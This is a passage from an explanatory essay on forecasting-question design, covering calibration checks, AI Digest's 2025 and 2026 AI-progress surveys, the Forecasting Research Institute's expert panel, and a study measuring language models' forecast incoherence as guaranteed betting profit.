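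Some overprecision can show up before the outcome is known. If six people give 90% ranges for the cost of the largest training run in 2027 and two of those ranges don't overlap, at least one of the two must miss the true cost.

| Forecaster | 90% range |
|---|---|
| A | $0.5–2 billion |
| B | $1–3 billion |
| C | $2–6 billion |
| D | $2.5–10 billion |
| E | $8–30 billion |
| F | $20–100 billion |

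No cost falls within more than three of these ranges. A cost of $2.8 billion is within those of B, C and D, and $9 billion is within only those of D and E. At least three of the six ranges will therefore miss the actual cost, although each was given with 90% confidence.

One such question doesn't prove that the group is overconfident, because well-calibrated people sometimes have misleading information. But on average, only 10% of their ranges should miss. Half or more of the ranges can miss on at most one question in five, because any more would push the average above 10% even if every other range were right. If the ranges overlapped this little on eight of 15 questions, at least 27% of all the ranges would miss, and an analyst could calculate this years before the answers were known.

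The check gives only a minimum number of misses. If all six people had answered $2–3 billion, they would pass, but all could still be wrong. Typing errors can also look like overconfidence. Someone who types millions instead of billions gives a range that overlaps with nobody else's, so analysts should look for such errors first.

The same reasoning works for yes-or-no questions. If half the participants give an event a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, their average Brier score will be 0.45 whether or not the event happens, though each of them expects a score of about 0.05. Best guesses don't allow this check, because six people can name six different costs without any of them claiming to be sure.

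A 90% range omits the median and the split of the remaining 10% between the two sides, both of which quantile questions would record. Forecaster C might think that costs below $2 billion and above $6 billion are equally likely, or that almost all of that 10% is above $6 billion.

Hit rates alone don't show whether ranges are informative. The interval score, a standard proper rule, charges for width as well as for misses:

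Interval score for a 90% range = width + 20 × distance from the outcome to the range

The distance is zero if the range contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. If the training run costs $9 billion, D's range contains the outcome and scores 7.5. E's range also contains it but is wider, so it scores 22. C's range misses by $3 billion and scores 64.

### What AI Digest asked for

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes AI Digest's survey, which was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

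Respondents forecast seven numbers for the end of 2025 and gave probabilities for four yes-or-no questions, and everything was optional. AI Digest's partner, the AI Futures Project, treats each best guess as that person's median and reports the median of those medians. Only 35% to 39% of those who answered a numerical question also gave a valid 80% range.

RE-Bench tests AI systems on open-ended machine-learning problems, SWE-Bench Verified on fixing software bugs, Cybench on cybersecurity challenges, OSWorld on everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath on very hard mathematics problems. The revenue question covered the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the last question was about the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem.

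| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
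| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The typical forecaster did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, was too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, and was too cautious about Cybench, OSWorld and, most of all, revenue. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 85.8% in the last column may refer to the old figure.

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents were asked to aim for. Participants in laboratory experiments usually do much worse. The survey ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on the five benchmarks and 65% of the time on revenue and public concern.

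Seven outcomes are too few to show that the respondents were well calibrated, however many people answered. The RE-Bench outcome was so close to the typical best guess that even very narrow ranges around that guess would have contained it. People who chose to add a range may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Benchmarks scored in percentages have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far off a forecast can be.

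The four yes-or-no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. The organisers counted the first three as having happened and dropped persuasion because OpenAI had stopped rating it. The average Brier score for the three is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void the chemical, biological and nuclear question too, because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without it, the score would have been 0.14. With so few questions, the decision about how to resolve one of them changed the score more than question format plausibly could.

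### A stale revenue figure

AI Digest gave respondents recent values for each benchmark and for revenue as starting points. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess the current values, which participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did badly. But if a forecaster multiplies the displayed number by a growth factor, any error in that number carries over into the forecast.

The revenue question asked for annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The $4.7 billion starting value was the sum of $3.6 billion for OpenAI as of August 2024, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. Epoch AI now estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

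Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion and seems to have got there by multiplying the displayed value. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she first suspected that her forecast was so far off because she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. She then realised that she "must have" multiplied the starting value by whatever growth factor seemed right. She was reconstructing her reasoning more than a year later, but her account suggests that misreading "annualised" would have made little difference to her answer.

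Epoch AI estimated how much a current revenue figure would have improved the forecasts. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts seemed to expect revenue to grow two- to threefold a year. Tripling the current figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. On this estimate, the outdated figure accounts for less than a quarter of the $14.4 billion miss.

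That estimate depends on how respondents used OpenAI's $4.7 billion figure. Tripling it gives $14.1 billion, so the median respondent, who answered $16 billion, must have used a larger factor or adjusted for the figure's age.

| How the median respondent reached $16 billion | Same reasoning from $6.4 billion | Share of the miss explained |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied the displayed value by 3.4 | $21.8 billion | 40% |
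| Assumed growth of 2.5 times a year for the 16 months since August 2024 | $16 billion | None |

Epoch AI's figure lies between the two. Most of the miss remains even in the first row, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

The form contained a second possible anchor. AI Digest told respondents that OpenAI had projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, and noted that this implied a higher annualised figure by December. Someone who used $11.6 billion for OpenAI anyway and tripled the other two companies' figures would have reached $14.9 billion, close to the median. The answers alone can't show which number people started from.

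### Starting values for the benchmarks

The Cybench figure was also out of date. AI Digest showed 35%, but the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. A respondent who expected a gain of 27 points from 35% would have answered 62%, the median. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the 20-point miss. Epoch AI doesn't discuss this. It suggests instead that some respondents ignored the trend in scores and others expected companies to hide high scores on a cybersecurity test to avoid scrutiny.

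On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents probably started from different numbers. The best score was 55% when the survey opened, and some respondents who explained slower forecasts started from that figure. In December, OpenAI announced 71.7% for its o3 model, and the organisers updated the reference values some weeks after the survey's release. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the o3 score under their own rules because it came from the best of five attempts per problem, and they put the record at the end of December at 62%. The median forecast was too high, although a low starting value should have made forecasts too low. Epoch AI notes that some forecasters expected rapid gains because companies train their models specifically for this benchmark.

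FrontierMath comes closest to testing the effect of the displayed value, because o3 also raised its best score during the survey, from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points below the eventual 40.7% before the o3 announcement and roughly 10 points above it afterwards. The median forecast rose by about 40 points when the best score rose by 22. The overall median of 40% looks accurate largely because it combines forecasts that were too low with others that were too high.

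These results cannot separate anchoring from the effect of new information, because the announcement was real news about AI progress. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since about 140 people answered before the announcement and 275 afterwards. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, whereas Epoch AI, whose tests the organisers used for the final result, measured a best score of 18.7% for o3. To test for anchoring, an organiser could randomly show some people the August revenue figure and others the December one, with the dates attached, or show some people no figure.

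### Forecasts above the ceiling

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a strong human solution, so a model can score above 1. The benchmark has seven tasks, with estimated maximum scores from 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible overall score is the average of these maximums, 1.82. Some respondents forecast more than that, and Epoch AI suspects that they weren't considering the limit.

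A slider that stopped at 1.82 would have prevented these answers, as a closed range on Metaculus does. But that limit is an estimate, and if the true result were higher, nobody could have forecast it. AI Digest told respondents that the maximum with unlimited time was uncertain but around 2.0, so a forecast of 1.9 was consistent with the form. A slider can also hide misunderstandings. Someone who thinks scores run from 0 to 10 and wants to enter 3 would have to settle for 1.82, and the organiser would see an optimistic forecast instead of a mistake.

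Bins hide impossible forecasts. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied the question as *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*. Its top bin was "1.6 or more", and traders gave that bin a 14% chance in January 2025. A trader who expected 1.7 and one who expected an impossible 3.0 would both have bought shares in it.

### What a median of best guesses leaves out

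A median of best guesses doesn't depend on how high the highest guesses are. If five people forecast revenue of $8, $12, $16, $20 and $30 billion, the median is $16 billion. If the last two had said $60 billion and $200 billion, it would still be $16 billion. The spread of the guesses measures how much the forecasters disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. Five people could all guess $16 billion while each giving a 20% chance that revenue exceeds $40 billion.

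Revenue was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the survey's median forecast, but 57.7% of the 111 optional revenue ranges included that figure. More than half of the people who gave a range had therefore considered such an outcome reasonably likely, which the survey's headline figure did not show.

Metaculus asked the same question in the continuous format, as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*. An early version of its community forecast, from seven people, had a median of $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's. Its 25th percentile was $8.7 billion, its 75th percentile was $29.8 billion, and it gave a 15% chance to more than $40 billion. Interpolating between the last two figures gives about a 24% chance of at least $30.4 billion. A company deciding how many data centres to build would have learned from this curve, but not from the survey's median, that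 it should plan for the possibility of revenue reaching double its central forecast.

Seven forecasters are too few to show that the continuous format is more accurate. Their forecast also included a 6.5% chance of revenue below $5 billion, the bottom of the range. The displayed revenue was $4.7 billion, but the companies had actually reached $6.4 billion, so revenue would have had to fall by more than a fifth to be below $5 billion.

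### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on January 25, 2026. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, the help that AI gives people and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Two of the new questions concern the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, and the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Neither measure is capped at 100%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs.

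Manifold also offers binned versions of both. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave the highest probability, 29%, to 170–175, and the bins implied a median of about 172. Cotra had forecast 169 in January, when the record was 154 and the index was rising by 15.5 points a year.

On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the March prices imply a median of about 3.9 months. METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). That falls in the bin from 3.5 to 4 months, which had a 17% probability. The bin for under 3 months had 18%.

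Cotra's own forecasts show why the choice of quantity matters. In January 2026 she forecast the time horizon itself for the end of the year, giving a median and two quantiles. The longest reported horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so her answers can be converted into doubling times over 12 months.

| Cotra's forecast | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 7.3 months |
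| Median | 24 hours | 5.2 months |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 3.9 months |

Measured by doubling time, progress has been faster than Cotra's 80th percentile. Measured by the time horizon itself, her forecast looks good, because METR's November report gives up to 27 hours for public models. The two results conflict because METR now uses new, harder tasks. Cotra had expected the old tasks to run out, and described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, "probably around 40 hours" in reality. A survey form that accepted only numbers would have recorded the 40 hours without her caveat about measurement.

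She revised her January forecast within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that a model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours on tasks like the old ones. Later in the year, she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the January forecast had already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

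Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most other forecasters also underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The review compares groups of people rather than question formats.

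Revenue was the other quantity Cotra had badly underestimated for 2025. For December 2026, she forecast $110 billion for the three companies, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. A form that asked for both the amount and the growth factor could have flagged the mismatch before she submitted it.

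Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annualised revenue for the generative AI industry in June 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned two thirds of that, they had passed Cotra's median six months early while staying well inside her range. The companies' own figures aren't directly comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share. SpaceX has also bought xAI, so the answer to a question about the three companies' combined revenue now depends on how the organisers separate xAI's revenue from SpaceX's.

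## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began asking a standing group of forecasters about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first three surveys, or waves. The panel asks selected experts directly about AI quantities, but it did not include a randomized comparison of question formats. The panel is useful here because it asks each expert for a range, so an analyst can tell how unsure the experts are as well as how much they disagree.

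In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and typically spend 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions. About 28% of those who accepted the invitation had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, compared with 14% of everyone invited, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

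### Quartiles on a chart

Most numerical questions ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Forecasters see background information and past values, then type their answers or drag points on a chart. The institute scores the answers with the S-score, the quantile score that Zhu and colleagues used. A few questions ask for a single best guess, and yes-or-no questions ask for a probability.

The survey software is meant to reject quantiles that are out of order, and the analysts delete any that get through. Their corrections and deletions together affect less than 1% of forecasts. That is a far lower share than in Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, but because the software blocks invalid answers, the figure doesn't show how many people misunderstood the question.

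The table shows three of the panel's forecasts. Each figure is the median of the experts' answers for that percentile.

| Quantity | 25% point | Median | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global private investment in AI in 2030 | $175 billion | $260 billion | $400 billion |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Year when most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

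The investment question uses a series from Our World in Data, which put the 2024 total at $130 billion. The series leaves out companies' spending on internal research and data centres, so the forecasts do not cover total AI spending.

Half of each expert's probability lies outside the two quartiles, and the panel doesn't collect estimates of how far it extends. Murphy and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each expert's three answers, or a beta curve if the quantity has a maximum, but warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. For example, a gamma curve through the investment figures gives roughly a 1 in 300 chance of more than $1 trillion in 2030, while a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 70. Asking for 5% and 95% points, as the tournament did, would have narrowed the difference between these estimates.

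The work-hours question had an outdated starting value, like the revenue question in AI Digest's survey. Forecasters saw a figure of 2% for current use, which came from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% is nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the revised one. The experts might have given a different forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

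### Data centres and coding scores

In November and December 2025, the panel's fourth wave asked about the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 megawatts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The institute notes that the experts' figure fits the International Energy Agency's projections of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The post gives only medians, so it doesn't show how unsure the experts were.

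The same wave shows why the spread of forecasts matters. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast, but a quarter of the superforecasters had forecast at least 60% by 2030. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Each is worth nearly seven points, so 33% means five solved problems, and one lucky model can raise the record substantially.

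The median probability for a single event can hide a similar minority. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, while a tenth of the experts gave at least a 44.5% chance. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, though the question's official answer still depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute and a panel of mathematicians.

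### One benchmark, asked two ways

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and for the date when the horizon would reach eight hours.

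| Group | Longest horizon by end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

The last two columns are calculated from the medians, counting to the end of each year. They imply that the typical expert expected progress in 2026 to be more than five times as fast as progress afterwards. These forecasts could be coherent, because progress could slow down, but the question format may have contributed to the gap, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents may also have doubted that METR could measure a time horizon of eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people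 eight hours or less.

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at a record 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only about 18 minutes below the experts' median, with more than seven months to go.

METR's November 2026 figures can't settle how far off the experts were. They put public models at up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate and on new, harder tasks. There are at least two rough ways to convert that into an 80% horizon:

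- In the spring, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Planned Obsolescence gave the 50% horizon of a model released in February as about 12 hours. If the same ratio of eight still held, 27 hours would mean about 3.4 hours, exactly the experts' median.
- METR found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it would have been about 11 hours by the time of METR's report, three times the experts' median.

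The growth-based figure seems closer to the truth, since the ratio would mean that the 80% record barely moved in six months. But it assumes that both success rates improve at the same speed. If the institute had published the quartiles in its summary, readers could at least see whether the experts had considered 11 hours.

Even a full distribution doesn't show what forecasters think the event would mean. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark, by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the institute's blog post for calling superforecasters the most "bullish" group without mentioning their doubts about the test. One superforecaster had written that with AI systems tested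 every two weeks, a system would eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the quotations come from the institute's full report.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A group's forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula:

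Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

Y is the outcome and I is an expert chosen at random. The first term is the average variance of the experts' own distributions, and the second is the variance of their means.

Suppose one expert's distribution for AI investment has a mean of $200 billion and a standard deviation of $80 billion, and another's has a mean of $400 billion and a standard deviation of $120 billion. The average of the two variances is 10,400, which reflects the experts' own uncertainty, and the variance of the means is 10,000, which reflects their disagreement. The total variance is 20,400, which gives a standard deviation of $143 billion. Collecting only best guesses would have missed the experts' own uncertainty, which accounts for 51% of the total variance.

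Across all questions where experts could express uncertainty, individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. For work hours in 2030, the typical expert's interquartile range was 9% to 28%, and the interquartile range of the experts' medians was 9% to 30%. Pooling all the experts' distributions gives a wider range of 7.3% to 34.6%.

For work hours, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030. Both their uncertainty and their disagreement with one another grew, but disagreement grew faster.

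The split could help someone decide how to improve a forecast. If the institute identifies the most accurate experts as questions resolve, it can give them more weight and reduce the uncertainty that comes from disagreement. The uncertainty in those experts' own forecasts would remain.

However, the 49% depends on the experts' ranges being honest and well calibrated. If their standard deviations were half as large as they should be, which would be ordinary overprecision, correcting them would quadruple the variance from the experts' own uncertainty and raise its share of the total to 79%. The panel will be able to check the experts' calibration as questions resolve. Murphy and colleagues also cite research showing that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated, so the pooled range represents the experts' beliefs well but is not necessarily the best forecast.

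### Why a 55% vote share is not a 55% probability

One question in the first wave described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to survey the panel in December 2030 to score the answers.

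The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, an online essay from the same month, objects that nobody had given such a probability. It compares the question to an election forecast, where predicting that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

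The three invented forecasters below all expect 55% of panellists to choose "rapid", on average.

| Belief about the vote | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that most panellists choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 55%, standard deviation 5 points | 55% | 84% |
| Bell curve around 55%, standard deviation 20 points | 55% | 60% |
| Even chance of two worlds, where 90% or 20% choose "rapid" | 55% | 50% |

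The expected share of panellists who will say "rapid" in 2030 equals the probability that a randomly picked panellist will say it. This equals the probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. Otherwise the two can differ widely. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it if it doesn't, should answer about 23%.

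The scoring rule also makes the answers harder to interpret. The essay gives the example of a survey on what share of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a person who is 51% sure of an eruption might answer 100%. But the institute scores its single-number forecasts by squared error, which makes the expected share, about 51%, the best answer. A respondent who knows the rule will therefore give something close to a probability, while one who doesn't may give the most likely vote. The answers don't show which of the two a respondent gave.

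By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed its wording. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and the institute made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress, an easy mistake after reading three long scenarios.

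Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expect AI to have nearly solved FrontierMath by 2030. This third kind of percentage is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%. It would leave out an expert with a median of 85%, even one who saw an almost even chance of a score of 90%.

The eighth wave asked about artificial general intelligence in a better way. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that it exists. This is a threshold question about a vote share, so the answer really is a probability. The median expert said 80%, then gave the dates in the earlier table on the assumption that it happens. The institute's headline for this result mentions a median forecast of 2050, but that date is conditional. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the even-odds date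 is in the late 2050s. (This combines medians from two questions, so it is approximate.)

### No option below "slow"

The essay mainly objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a song as good as a major label's, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The essay called this close to artificial general intelligence and said the lowest option should describe little or no progress. Otherwise, it argued, the slow scenario could act as an anchor and make fast progress look normal.

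One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, that other questions in the panel covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some respondents had said the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed, however, that the results should have mentioned the "best match" wording.

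Progress since then supports the institute's choice of baseline, at least for software. METR's figure of 27 hours is well beyond the eight-hour jobs in the slow scenario, although METR's tasks have checkable answers and many freelance jobs don't. The figure isn't evidence about household robots. The criticism of the design still stands, because an expert who expected AI to stall in 2025 and one who expected steady improvement would both have had to classify their views as "slow".

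Leaving out an option can also change the probabilities people give to the others, because people lean towards equal shares for the options they are shown (partition dependence). If this tendency were as strong as it was among the decision analysts, adding a fourth scenario would lower the 23% for rapid progress to about 21%. Anchoring could have a larger effect, but only an experiment could measure it.

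### Tests of format inside the panel

Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the institute had tested different default values in the forecasting charts and different orders for the answer options. They planned to publish the results and to test question wording and question order. The institute's summaries of the fourth and eighth waves do not include results from these tests.

The default values matter especially for numerical forecasts, because a forecaster who drags points on a chart has to start from wherever the software puts them. If the panel were split into two random groups of about 170 experts, and answers were as spread out as those on work hours, a test would probably detect a shift in the median from 18% to 24% but miss a shift to 20%.

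## Separate questions and contradictory answers: language models as forecasters

A study of experts can compare only a few versions of a question, because each version needs its own large group of people. A language model can answer hundreds of versions, each in a new session with no memory of the others. This makes models well suited to testing whether separate yes-or-no questions produce incoherent answers. These tests controlled the format closely, but they covered stock returns, news events and simulated worlds, not AI compute, costs or benchmark scores.

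### Fourteen questions about one return

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast stock returns for the next trading day. They drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name.

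Four bins covered every possible return: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. The four bins, their six pairs and their four groups of three make 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability of each event in a separate session. The probabilities of three bins determine a coherent forecast, because the fourth bin gets the remainder and the other events are sums of bins. The other 11 answers can therefore contradict those three.

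### The profit a bettor could guarantee

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as betting profit. Suppose a bettor can bet for or against any event at the odds implied by the model's probability. If the probabilities contradict each other, some combination of bets makes money whatever happens. Such a combination is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists. The measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes:

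Guaranteed profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return lands in bin j, and 0 otherwise. The minimum over bins is the profit the bettor is certain to make wherever the return lands, and the limit on stakes stops the bettor from raising that profit indefinitely by betting more.

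Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with a particularly incoherent set of answers. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, which add up to 0.7833. Asked separately about a small move in either direction, it gave 0.8167. A bettor can buy $1 bets on the fall and the rise for 78.33 cents in total, and sell a $1 bet on a small move in either direction for 81.67 cents. If the move is small, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. If it is large, none of the bets pays out. Either way the bettor keeps 3.34 cents on $3 of stakes, a guaranteed profit of $0.0111 per dollar.

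The guaranteed profit is also the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to move, up or down, for the whole set to become consistent. Here, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up. The invented forecaster who gave 25% for a training cost above $3 billion and 30% for one above $10 billion would score 0.025, because moving both answers to 27.5% makes them consistent.

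A forecaster can score zero by being perfectly coherent and still make very bad forecasts. For example, someone could be certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

### From a fifth of a point to 20 points

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To become coherent, GPT-OSS-120B's answers had to change by about 0.2 percentage points and Mistral Small 3.2's by about 20. If a model were that incoherent about a single event and its opposite, as Mistral Small 3.2 was on average, the two probabilities would add up to about 140% or 60%.

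Even the most coherent model made errors too large to come from rounding. Its guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, while rounding to four decimal places can produce at most 0.00005.

The more coherent models were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two orderings. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. There was little room for skill because next-day returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve with the standard deviation of the previous 60 days, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a score of about 0.205.

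Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic, because the Brier score penalises incoherence whatever the outcome. For Mistral Small 3.2, this penalty is at least 0.003 per question, roughly a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. Andrews and Sarkar point out another problem with the accuracy scores. Several models have training data that runs past the test dates, so they may have seen the outcomes.

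### Asking the questions together

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the questions in several ways, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Every effect in the table was statistically significant.

| Change to the separate questions | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
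| Add the share of the past 60 returns in each bin | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those shares itself and then adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |

Asking about all 14 events at once works much like a binned question, because the model can make the probabilities consistent with one another. The remaining inconsistencies were about as large as rounding would produce. Pairing questions helped only when the logical connection was obvious, as it is between an event and its opposite.

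The two rows about past shares look odd side by side. One possible explanation is that a model counting 60 returns makes a different mistake in each session, while the shares printed in the question are always the same. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence. When GPT-OSS-120B answered each question in five sessions, 95% of its answers were identical in all five, and averaging the five answers brought only modest gains.

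The incoherence also grew when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about two stocks moving together raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Some of that increase is automatic, because adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit. To rule this out, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were connected. The closely connected sets still had a higher guaranteed profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

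### Coffee, phone batteries and a gut feeling of 70%

Another test added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Six of the seven notes raised incoherence significantly, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Irrelevant details increased the guaranteed profit up to tenfold.

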